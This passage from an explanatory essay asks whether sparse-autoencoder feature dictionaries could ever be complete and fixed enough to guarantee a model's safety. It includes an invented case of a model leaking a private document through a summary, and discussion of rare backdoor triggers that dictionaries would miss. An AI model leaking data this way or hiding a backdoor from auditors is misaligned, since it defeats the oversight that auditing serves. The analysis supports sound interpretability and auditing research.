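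Olah thought a complete set of features might give researchers "a hook to enumerate over" if they could solve superposition and make their methods work on very large models. He described this idea as a north star for his group's research, but called it vague and highly speculative and said it had a significant chance of not working.

### Four premises

Elhage and colleagues stated their proposal informally. To conclude that a system never does X, an auditor would need four premises.

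1. The list is complete. It includes every part that can affect what the system does.
2. The units are fixed. The system really consists of these parts, and another competent investigator would arrive at the same ones.
3. Each label states what its part does, on every input and not only on the examples that the labeller saw.
4. Someone who knows the parts and their connections can derive the behaviour of the whole.

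If all four conditions hold, the auditor can work out what the system would do and check that X is not among the possibilities. If any fails, the system may do X even though every entry on the list passed inspection. The list may omit the entry that matters. Another list that reconstructs the activations equally well may contain an entry the auditor would have rejected. A feature labelled "polite refusal" may also do something else in a language the labeller didn't check. Or several entries may cause harm in combination, even though each one is what it seems.

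Cyc's knowledge base meets the first three premises fairly well. Its staff could read everything it contained, and the facts it lacked don't matter here because an auditor is concerned with what the system contains. There is no rival list of assertions, and each assertion means what its author wrote. The staff still couldn't tell from reading the assertions what the system would conclude, so their experience is evidence about the fourth premise. Researchers who audit a neural network have to establish the first three as well.

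Auditors would also have to check every feature on the list. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. At one minute per feature and 2,000 working hours a year, checking them would take 250 person-years, an eighth of the labor Cycorp put into writing Cyc. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would take over 8,000 person-years to check at the same pace.

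Olah had two answers to the problem of size. First, features might come in families, such as "token X in language Y", so that a person could understand a family without studying each member. He compared this to a large database, which people can understand because it has a structure. Cyc's ontologists saved labour in a similar way when they replaced a hundred million statements about different animals with one rule. Second, AI systems could examine the features. Olah took this seriously but hoped to avoid it, since people would then have to trust the auditing model, and it might fail when other safety methods also fail.

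### Existence findings and exhaustive guarantees

An existence finding establishes that a system contains or does X. An exhaustive guarantee establishes that the system never does X on any input, and only this kind of result requires all four premises.

Suppose an auditor finds a feature labelled "unsafe code", raises its strength, and watches the model put a security hole into a program. The auditor has found something that can make the model write unsafe code. That finding would still hold if the dictionary left out half of the model's features, if another dictionary split this feature into three, or if most of the other labels were wrong. The auditor also doesn't have to derive the behaviour of the whole model, because they have observed the relevant part directly. The finding requires only that this one label be roughly right, which an experiment can test.

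Even a small error rate in the labels is a serious problem if the audit is meant to provide a guarantee. If 99.9 per cent of 30 million labels were correct, 30,000 would be wrong. The auditor wouldn't know which ones, and any of them might belong to a dangerous feature.

A search for existence findings can also tolerate false alarms. Sharkey and colleagues note that it may be hard to tell a feature that recognises deception from a mechanism that causes it. A method that flags both will still catch the mechanism, and people can then investigate each case. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues consider evaluations that look inside a model feasible today, despite the weaknesses of current dictionaries. This confusion would damage a guarantee much more, because the auditor would have to know whether each deception feature recognises deception or causes it.

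Many real audits end between these extremes, with a search that has found nothing. How strongly this suggests that the model has no flaw depends on how likely the search was to find one. Say an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and uses a method that finds 80 per cent of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.02/0.92, or about 2 per cent. The auditor has learned something useful without a complete list. But the 80 per cent figure usually comes from trials on models in which someone has planted a flaw, and it may not apply to flaws that arise in other ways.

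Engineers obtain exhaustive guarantees for some conventional software through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. Sharkey and colleagues describe the equivalent for AI as a proof that a system will behave as desired on any input from a given range. They consider such a proof well beyond current interpretability for large general systems. Researchers have proved limits on the accuracy of a one-layer network trained on an artificial task, and even that took great effort.

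### Three harmless rules

In this invented example, the fourth premise fails although the other three hold. An office has the following policy and no other rules about documents.

1. Staff may share any document that does not carry the mark "confidential".
2. A summary is a new document.
3. New documents start without any marks.

Ana has a merger plan that is marked confidential. She writes a one-page summary that gives the other company's name, the price and the date. The summary is a new document under rule 2, so it is unmarked under rule 3, and Ana may share it with anyone under rule 1. The policy therefore allows her to disclose the contents of a confidential file without sharing the file itself.

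A reviewer who reads the rules one at a time has no reason to object to any of them. Rule 1 protects confidential documents. Rule 2 is ordinary record-keeping, since a summary has its own author and date. Without something like rule 3, every blank page would be secret. None of the rules mentions releasing confidential information, so a search for such a rule would find nothing.

Checking the rules in pairs doesn't reveal the leak either. Without rule 1, Ana has no permission to share anything. Without rule 2, the summary could count as part of the plan and keep its mark. Without rule 3, new documents could start out as confidential. The leak occurs only with all three rules together, even though the list is complete, its units are fixed, and each rule does what its wording suggests.

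The office can add a rule that a summary must carry the same marks as its source, but the problem returns when somebody translates the plan or charts its figures. A rule that protected information rather than documents would be better, though staff would find it much harder to tell whether they were following it.

Someone who asks how the contents of a confidential file could get out, and works backwards, will probably find the leak within a minute. This is a fair defence of the fourth premise for small systems, but it becomes less convincing as systems grow, because ten rules form 120 groups of three, while 30 million form about 4.5 × 10^21. Working backwards avoids most of these groups, but the auditor must first describe the bad outcome in terms that connect with the rules.

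Features can combine in the same way. Imagine a language model with instructions to keep a certain document private, and three features that shape its response:

- "private text" fires on passages that the instructions mark as private, and makes the model less likely to copy them;
- "request for a summary" fires when a user wants the main points of something, and makes the model write them in new words;
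- "own earlier words" fires on text that the model has already written in the conversation, and makes the model more willing to reuse it.

A user asks for a summary of the document and then asks the model to email the summary to a stranger. "Private text" doesn't fire on the summary, because the instructions marked only the original. The other two features help the model write and then reuse the summary, and the private information goes out in the email.

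All three labels are correct, and an auditor who looks for a feature labelled "leaking secrets" won't find one. The subtler kind of claim that Elhage and colleagues suggested, in this case that every leaking feature stays out of circuits X, Y and Z, doesn't catch the leak either, because it is true only in that the model has no leaking features. CeSIA's *Critiques of Interpretability*, part of a textbook from a French AI safety centre, makes the more general objection that risk often comes from high-level behaviours rather than individual features.

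The network's auditor has a harder task than the office reviewer because features vary in strength, whereas each of the three rules either applies or doesn't. If "private text" did fire weakly on the summary, the outcome would depend on whether it outweighed "own earlier words", which can't be determined from the labels.

### What supporters and critics expect

Lenat and Marcus based their case for trusting Cyc on explanations of individual answers. They list explanation first among the sixteen abilities they think a trustworthy AI should have. A user should be able to keep asking "why?" until the answers reach basic facts, and each piece of knowledge along the way should have a known source. They admit that people don't usually hold one another to so high a standard. Language models don't meet it, and Lenat and Marcus consider them unsuitable for medical decisions and other work that requires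 an audit trail.

Such explanations would be valuable in Ana's office. If she asked a system like Cyc whether she could share the summary, its justification would include all three rules, and an attentive reader would notice the leak. But somebody has to ask first, because nobody can read the justifications for all of Cyc's possible conclusions in advance. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a few steps of reasoning could take Cyc from its assertions to trillions of trillions of new conclusions. A readable justification is therefore a good reason to trust the answer it belongs to, but gives much less reason to trust answers that nobody has requested yet.

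Amodei hopes for more than explanations of single answers, writing that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and set limits on the errors a model can make. Blocking *all* jailbreaks would be an exhaustive guarantee. His main forecast is more modest, though he would bet strongly on it. He expects interpretability to become an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. Anthropic's target was to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. A method could meet this target without a complete dictionary, provided the features it missed were not behind the most serious problems.

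By Amodei's figures, Anthropic had probably found no more than about 3 per cent of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. He also expected a model to contain millions of circuits, of which researchers had traced only a few. He conceded that even knowing every concept and circuit would leave a gap between theory and practical use.

Critics can point to symbolic AI, the tradition Cyc belongs to, whose programmers tried to produce intelligence by writing down explicit statements and conditions. Researchers who hope for a complete feature dictionary expect to find something similar inside a trained network, where the conditions already exist and need only be labeled. Cyc grew to tens of millions of assertions, comparable to the number of features Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, and still did not reason as Lenat had hoped. This suggests that symbolic AI did not fail because its lists were too short,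 so the size of the new dictionaries is not in itself encouraging.

The comparison is a little unfair to feature dictionaries. Lenat needed his list to produce competent behaviour, while a language model is already competent and its features only have to describe what it does. The criticism is stronger if networks don't store what they know as separate readable items. A model might follow a rule that no feature represents, or combine a few general features where a larger dictionary would list every combination. In that case, adding more entries could make the dictionary longer without making it a better description.

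In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott reject the bottom-up approach altogether. They regard AI models as complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following each molecule. A modern model takes up terabytes, and they argue that if researchers could explain its behaviour in about a paragraph, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. A short explanation will therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study and adjust patterns of activity across many neurons without first explaining the smallest parts.

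Their point about length is a good objection to seeking a summary that one person can remember. It is a weaker objection to enumeration, because its supporters accept an enormous list and can have a computer go through it. Some guarantees also don't require an explanation of the whole system. If a chess program checks each move against the rules before playing it, it will never play an illegal move, however obscure the rest of its code is. But nobody knows how to write such a check for lying or manipulation. Hendrycks and Hiscott's approach may give developers more control over a model, but it doesn't provide a guarantee for every input either.

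Interpretability researchers have the same disagreement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pragmatic camp, which works on whatever seems most likely to make future models safer and doesn't think this requires full understanding. An ambitious camp replies that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures. That is correct if "rule out" means an exhaustive guarantee, but it is no reason to dismiss an audit that finds a real flaw. The ambitious researchers accept that their tools still fall far short. They propose to measure progress by whether labels let someone predict when features fire, and whether the circuits they find are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. A method could do well on both measures for every behaviour researchers had chosen to study and still miss one nobody had thought of.

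## Completeness: whether the list of features can be finished

Auditing a model by listing its features works only if the list covers everything that can affect the model's behavior. Nobody has a complete list to compare a feature dictionary with, so researchers can't count what is missing. They can check whether the dictionary has features for concepts the model can clearly use, and measure how much of each activation the SAE fails to reconstruct.

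In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each trained a dictionary of more than ten million entries on one of their own commercial models. Those models are long out of date, but the results still illustrate how a list of features grows.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and the London boroughs

*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes three SAEs that Anthropic trained on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries fired on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.

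Many of the entries never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens, and the researchers called these dead. They made up 2 per cent of the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent of the middle one and 65 per cent of the largest. The largest had only about 12 million live entries, so Amodei's figure of over 30 million features for this model seems to include the dead ones. A few of the dead entries may have been for concepts too rare to appear in the sample, but the researchers mostly blamed the training procedure and expected to improve it.

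The researchers then checked whether the dictionaries had features for concepts the model could recall. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them. To find out whether a concept had its own feature, the researchers gave the model a text ending in the concept's name and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. The researchers could find features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs in the largest dictionary.

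The reconstruction can preserve information about something even when the dictionary has no entry for it. If one feature stands for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state, the two together identify New York City. This makes the dictionary a better description than the borough test suggests. But an auditor who reads the entries one at a time will still miss the city, because they will see only two geographical labels.

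Whether a concept had a feature depended heavily on how often people write about it. The researchers counted how often 100 to 200 names each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods occurred in text like the SAEs' training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. In each dictionary, a concept's chance of having a feature passed 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, this was a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features.

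The researchers could not tell whether what matters is a concept's frequency in the model's training data or in the SAEs', because the two sets of text were so similar. But the SAEs' training text contained none of the formatted conversations that Anthropic had used to finetune Claude, so a concept that comes up mainly in such conversations could be common in the model's training data but rare in the SAEs'.

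The researchers had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contained, and no way of recognising a complete set. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short. Finding all the features in every layer with the methods of the time would have taken much more computing than training the model.

### An illustration with a billion concepts

A dictionary can cover most of what happens in a model while missing nearly all of its concepts, as an illustration with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model has a billion concepts, which is Amodei's guess for even a small one, and that a concept's frequency is proportional to 1/rank, so the tenth most common occurs a tenth as often as the most common. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law, and Anthropic's researchers speculated that it might explain their own results.

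The n most common concepts then account for a share of all occurrences equal to

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000,000)

A sum of this kind is close to ln n + 0.58. For a million concepts, the share is 14.4/21.3, or 68 per cent.

| Size of list | Share of concepts listed | Share of occurrences covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 68% |
| 12 million | 1.2% | 79% |
| 34 million | 3.4% | 84% |
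| 100 million | 10% | 89% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of entries adds about 11 percentage points of coverage. Going from 1,000 entries to 10,000 therefore adds as much coverage as going from 100 million to a billion, which takes 900 million new entries.

If a dictionary covers 84 per cent of concepts and a typical token involves a hundred of them, an average of sixteen have no entry. Practically every activation would then contain at least one concept that the dictionary lacks.

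The rarest concepts also matter more to an auditor than their frequency suggests. Enumeration looked attractive because ordinary tests tend to miss rare behaviour, but an SAE learns from a sample of text, so it tends to miss rare concepts too. If someone trained a model to misbehave when it reads a phrase that occurs once in ten billion tokens, then by Anthropic's rule a dictionary would need about ten billion live entries before it was likely to include the phrase. The phrase would appear about four times in 40 billion tokens of SAE training data.

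Listing features still has an advantage over testing here, because rare behaviour can depend on common concepts. A model that lies about one obscure subject may use the same features it uses for its other lies, and an auditor could find those features in a much smaller dictionary.

### GPT-4 and the error that size does not remove

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4. They trained it on 40 billion tokens, using activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Their SAE kept only the k largest strengths on each input.

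They largely solved the problem of dead entries. Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of the entries in their experiments died. They initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trained dead entries to model the reconstruction error. With these changes, only 7 per cent of the 16 million entries were dead.

The team also trained many smaller dictionaries and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the error from the size of the dictionary. With n entries, of which k fire on each token, it is:

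L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the squared reconstruction error, as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. The first term shrinks as the dictionary size n grows, but the second, which the team calls the irreducible loss, does not depend on n.

With k = 128, the formula gives an error of about 28 per cent for a million entries, 23 per cent for 16 million and 20 per cent for 1.6 billion. The error never falls below about 18 per cent, however many entries are added. Raising k to 512, which lets more entries fire, lowers this floor only to about 16 per cent. The figures for dictionaries larger than those the team tested are extrapolations, and the true curve may bend at those sizes.

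The team had been unsure whether there should be a floor. They suggested that activations might contain structure other than sparse features or, in the extreme case, plain noise. An auditor could perhaps ignore noise. But if the model uses structure that SAEs cannot express as sparse features, a list of such features will omit it, however long the list is.

A separate test measured how much the missing part matters to the model. When the team replaced GPT-4's real activation with the SAE's reconstruction, its predictions became about as bad as those of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2 per cent on an older measure, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero. Both results are accurate, but the first is much more useful for judging whether a dictionary is complete, because zeroing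 the activation damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well on the older measure.

The list of features is also harder to finish for larger models. When Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, the larger ones needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and each increase in dictionary size reduced their error less than it did for smaller models.

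Even zero reconstruction error wouldn't prove that a dictionary was complete in the sense an auditor needs. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation with a single active entry, by having one entry for each possible activation. Such a dictionary would list everything the model could ever compute, but it would be as hard to read as the activations themselves.

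### What the unexplained part consists of

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the reconstruction errors in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used openly available SAEs for Gemma and Llama, two families of language models, and about 247,000 activations. They first tested how much of the error a linear map could predict from the original activation.

If a linear map can predict a dictionary's error from the activation, the cause may be missing entries. Noise or more complicated structure would generally be harder to predict. Suppose an activation has three coordinates (a, b, c), each standing for one concept, and the dictionary has entries for only the first two. The error is always (0, 0, c). A linear map that keeps only the third coordinate predicts this error perfectly, and adding an entry for the third concept would remove it.

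Linear maps predicted 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE, and 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the size of the errors. They predicted less of the error for larger dictionaries, as we would expect if those dictionaries included some of the features that smaller ones miss.

The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, looks like a different kind of problem. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude with the number of active entries held fixed. The researchers also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its target less accurately than the other did, and its features were harder to interpret. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer concepts that are missing only because the dictionary has no entry for them.

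The remaining error probably matters to the model's output. When researchers put reconstructions back into the model, the linear and nonlinear parts of the error each worsened its predictions in proportion to their size. A slower search for the best feature strengths hardly reduced the nonlinear part, but information from SAEs on earlier layers reduced it more, so some of the remainder may be recoverable without a larger dictionary.

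Engels and colleagues found that large dictionaries mostly had high error on the same passages as small ones. They could predict a larger SAE's error on each token well by multiplying a small SAE's error on that token by one fixed number. This is probably because a larger dictionary removes only part of the error on any one token. It may have entries for a few more of the concepts there, but the rarest concepts are still missing and the nonlinear part of the error is about as large as before. Passages with many rare concepts or a large nonlinear part therefore have high error with every dictionary.

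An auditor could use a small dictionary, which takes little compute, to find out which kinds of text a large one will describe badly, and then apply other methods to that text. The errors don't identify what the large dictionary is missing there, though.

### Curved families of features

Some concepts take a range of values instead of being either present or absent. A model might represent the time of day as a position on a circle, with midnight between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, call such curved families feature manifolds and work out how they could use up a dictionary's entries.

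Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE must reconstruct each point using only one direction from its dictionary. With 4 evenly spaced directions, the average squared error is 0.18. With 8 it is 0.05, and with 24 it is 0.006. Each increase makes the reconstruction more accurate, but the dictionary still covers only the time of day.

Training adds entries wherever they reduce the average loss the most. Suppose the time of day matters on one token in ten. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, a 25th direction on the circle lowers the average loss by about 0.00004. A first entry for a concept that occurs on one token in 100,000 lowers it by at most 0.00001. Training therefore adds the next entry to the circle, and keeps adding entries there until the circle has about forty.

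Forty entries for one circle wouldn't matter much in a dictionary of millions, but surfaces with more dimensions can take up far more. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial hollow spheres, the loss on the higher-dimensional spheres kept falling until the SAEs had used at least 10,000 entries.

They also treated the problem more generally. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a feature with m entries is proportional to 1/m^β. The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

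- If β is greater than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its number of entries N.
- If β is less than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and an ever larger share of the entries goes to features the SAE has already found.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary with ten times as many entries would capture only five times as many features. In one simulation, a single manifold among otherwise ordinary features took up so many entries that a dictionary with 100 million entries captured only 3 million features.

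Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real language models, because nobody knows the true values of α and β. Some of their evidence suggests that it doesn't. Real features vary in strength as well as position, and when the researchers added this variation to their artificial data, the SAEs usually stopped after about two entries per dimension. A heavily covered manifold would also produce many live entries pointing in nearly the same direction, but the researchers found few of these in dictionaries for a Gemma model. They found more in an image-recognition model, though duplicated entries could explain this. Manifolds could therefore make a very large dictionary much less complete than its size suggests, but they don't yet explain the gaps in existing dictionaries well.

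### Dictionaries for rare subjects

An SAE learns a rare concept more easily if its training text mentions the concept more often. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a small sample of text about a subject, search a large collection for similar text, and continue training an existing SAE on what they find.

In one experiment, researchers expanded 9,200 tokens from physics papers into 13.9 million tokens of related web text and used that text to train a dictionary of about 16,000 entries for a Gemma model. For comparison, they trained the same dictionary further on general web text. They counted a token as covered if it was among the ten next tokens that some feature promoted most strongly. The physics dictionary covered considerably more of the rare tokens in physics papers, many of which were technical terms.

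In a second experiment, the researchers improved a program that guesses people's professions from their biographies. The program had learned to rely on gender because its training examples were all male professors and female nurses. The researchers removed the features responsible. When they used specialised dictionaries to do this, accuracy for the group with the worst results increased by 12.5 per cent. They needed only five biographies to start the search for training text.

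Muhamed and colleagues also tried a training loss that gives extra weight to the examples an SAE reconstructs worst. The resulting dictionaries were better at detecting rare concepts, but their features gave less precise control over the model.

These methods make a dictionary more complete on a chosen subject. An auditor worried about a particular kind of weapon can collect a few texts about it and look for the relevant features without first training a billion-entry dictionary. This is a promising way to get existence findings, but it can't supply the complete list needed for an exhaustive guarantee, because nobody can collect sample texts for a danger they haven't thought of. Cyc's developers similarly chose a subject to fill in when they added medical knowledge for the Cleveland Clinic.

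### Wider coverage since 2024

The main open releases since then have much smaller dictionaries than the largest ones for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, but they cover many more layers of each model. Companies may have trained larger dictionaries that they haven't described publicly.

Google's release for its Gemma 3 models is the most extensive of these. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for every layer of five models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Most layers have dictionaries of 16,000 and 256,000 entries. Only four layers in each model have one with a million entries, a thirtieth the size of Anthropic's largest. On the download page for one set, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google's developers generally recommend 64,000 or 256,000 entries even where a larger dictionary is available.

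He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a similar release for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Their dictionaries for the smallest model have 16,000 or 65,000 entries. The total reaches the millions only because they trained a separate dictionary at three places in each of 28 layers. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how models select their output language, also used public dictionaries of 10,000 to 100,000 features.

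A model's behaviour depends on all its layers, so even a perfect list of features for the middle layer would not satisfy the first premise. Researchers also need features from many layers to trace circuits. But dictionaries that cover every layer can still miss concepts. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced "full coverage at scale", it meant that the whole Gemma 3 family now had these tools.

He and colleagues also found a case where larger dictionaries performed worse. On the outputs of the attention layers, which move information between tokens, reconstructions from the 65,000-entry dictionaries preserved the model's performance less reliably than those from the 16,000-entry ones, even though the same number of entries fired in both. The researchers suspect that the larger dictionaries had split stable features into smaller, less consistent pieces.

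### The cost of each entry

Based on Liu's totals, Cycorp's ontologists took an average of about eight minutes to write each assertion. At that rate, writing the 12 million live entries in Anthropic's largest dictionary would have taken 800 person-years. Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 people in May 2024 and published its results eight months after its paper on a much smaller model. If all 18 had worked on nothing else for those eight months, they would have spent 12 person-years, or about seven seconds per live entry.

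This is a rough comparison, since it leaves out the cost of the computers and some of the contributors may have worked elsewhere in the company. But the difference is so large that no reasonable correction would eliminate it. Training produced the entries without anyone writing them, and a person no longer has to label each one. Anthropic's researchers had Claude models write explanations of features and score how well the explanations matched the text on which the features fired.

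Automation therefore removes the part of the coverage problem that took Cyc's developers the most labour. An SAE team that wants more entries needs more computing and more text, and the computing grows faster than the dictionary. The computing required is proportional to the number of entries multiplied by the number of training steps. If the training text has to include each concept a fixed number of times, ten times as many entries need ten times as much text and a hundred times as much computing. Gao and colleagues found a slower increase for GPT-4, which works out to about 45 times as much computing, but they noted that this trend cannot continue forever.

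On these figures, going from 12 million live entries to a billion would take about 1,500 to 7,000 times as much computing for a single layer. More efficient designs may reduce this considerably. Both the Anthropic and OpenAI researchers suggested SAEs that use only some of their parts on each input.

Even with more computing power, researchers would not know when to stop adding features. Lenat's estimates of how much knowledge Cyc needed differed by a factor of 400, and Anthropic's researchers had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has. A Cyc ontologist who noticed a missing fact could at least type it in. A researcher who notices that a London borough has no feature can find a direction for it from labelled examples, or train another SAE on more text about London, but only because they already know that the borough exists.

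Gaps in the two lists also have different consequences. Cyc could not use a fact that nobody had entered, but Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, including those for which the researchers found no feature. An auditor of a language model therefore has to worry about knowledge that the model can use but the dictionary doesn't list.

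## Fixed units: whether there is one correct list of features

The second premise of the argument for enumeration is that a model has fixed units. Without this premise, two teams could train dictionaries that each cover everything the same model can use but have different entries. An auditor who had read every entry in the first dictionary, found nothing alarming and approved the model would then have to start again with the second.

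### How features split

Bricken and colleagues found early on that a dictionary's features depend on its size. They trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on the same small language model. The smallest had one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits. The middle one had three, and the largest had many more. They called this feature splitting.

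In the middle dictionary, one base64 feature fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the passages on which it fired most strongly and found ordinary text. The split also matches differences in the model's predictions. After a digit, the model gives less probability to another digit, because the tokenizer would have joined the two digits into one token. An auditor with only the smallest dictionary would not have known that the model makes these distinctions.

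Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some idealised set of features, and that smaller dictionaries describe the same things in less detail. Choosing the right size would then matter less than it seems. But in their own results, features from a smaller dictionary sometimes merged as well as split in a larger one. If a larger dictionary only added detail, it would split features without combining parts of different ones.

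### Six parts or nine combinations

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) explains how a larger dictionary can merge features, using the example of a network that represents three shapes in three colours. A small dictionary can list the six parts (red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle). A larger one can list the nine combinations, such as "blue square". Either list describes every coloured shape, but the longer one has no entry for blue.

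The sparsity penalty favours the longer list, the list of combinations. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions b and s of length 1, a blue square produces the activation b + s. The list of parts reconstructs this exactly with two entries, whose strengths of 1 add up to 2. The list of combinations also reconstructs it exactly, with one entry that has direction (b + s)/√2 and strength √2, or about 1.41. Its penalty is therefore 29 per cent lower. An SAE that keeps only the k largest strengths has no such penalty, but a combined entry still frees one of the k places for another entry.

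The gap between the lists widens quickly with more attributes. Imagine objects with ten attributes (colour, shape, size and so on), each with ten possible values. A dictionary can list the values singly or combine attributes in groups:

| Attributes per entry | Entries needed | Entries active on each object | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 500 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 2 | 4.5 |
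| 10 | 10 billion | 1 | 3.2 |

All four dictionaries reconstruct every object exactly, and each incurs a lower penalty than the one above it. At a minute per entry, an auditor could read the first in under two hours, while the last would take about 83,000 person-years. No one could train the last one, but a dictionary of 200,000 entries is modest by current standards. The longer lists are also worse at describing new objects, because an SAE can learn an entry for a combination only if that combination occurs in its training text. The hundred single values can describe a new combination without a separate entry for it.

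Fixing a dictionary's size does not determine its entries. There are 945 ways to sort ten attributes into five pairs. If the attributes are independent and equally strong, all 945 resulting dictionaries have 500 entries, no reconstruction error and the same penalty. If two training runs produced pairings at random, their dictionaries would share one entry in nine on average.

### Moving features between dictionaries

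Leask and colleagues tested whether real dictionaries behave like this. They compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, and two for a Gemma model. They took an entry from a larger dictionary, inserted it into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the entry had added information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, which was now being counted twice.

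Testing every combination of insertions would have taken too much computing, so the researchers sorted entries by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure". Most of the remaining entries resembled entries in the smaller dictionary, and the researchers could swap them for those counterparts. Some resembled several entries at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

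To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE to reconstruct each of the first SAE's 49,152 feature directions from about four entries in a new dictionary of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein was broken down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When a language model was given descriptions of a feature's components, it picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. The components also closely resembled the entries of an ordinary SAE dictionary of 3,072, so the 49,152-entry dictionary seems to consist partly of combinations of that smaller dictionary's entries.

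This is good evidence that entries in large dictionaries often have parts, but weaker evidence that the parts are the true units. The second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German-speaking scientists may be in the remaining 45 per cent. The experiment also doesn't establish that GPT-2 represents Einstein by combining these parts when it runs. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a correct set of units exists. They didn't test very large dictionaries, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

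### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which are generated from a number called the seed. If a model had one correct list of features and SAEs found it, changing the seed would not change the features they learned.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's directions. They counted an entry as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

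By this test, two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries for Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42 per cent of their entries. Two dictionaries of 131,000 entries for the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. The overlap generally fell as dictionaries grew, whereas we would expect it to rise if larger dictionaries were closing in on a final list. Among nine Pythia dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight.

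Many of the unshared features are interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well when it would fire. The best match the algorithm found for it in the other dictionary was a feature for short fragments inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE would have had no sign that the citation feature was missing.

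The design of the SAE explains some of the disagreement between dictionaries. Dictionaries trained with a penalty on feature strengths agreed more than those that keep only the k largest, and earlier studies of smaller penalty-based dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90 per cent agreement. Longer training also increased agreement. Still, Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing the space of activations, not a universal list of the features the model uses.

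### More training data

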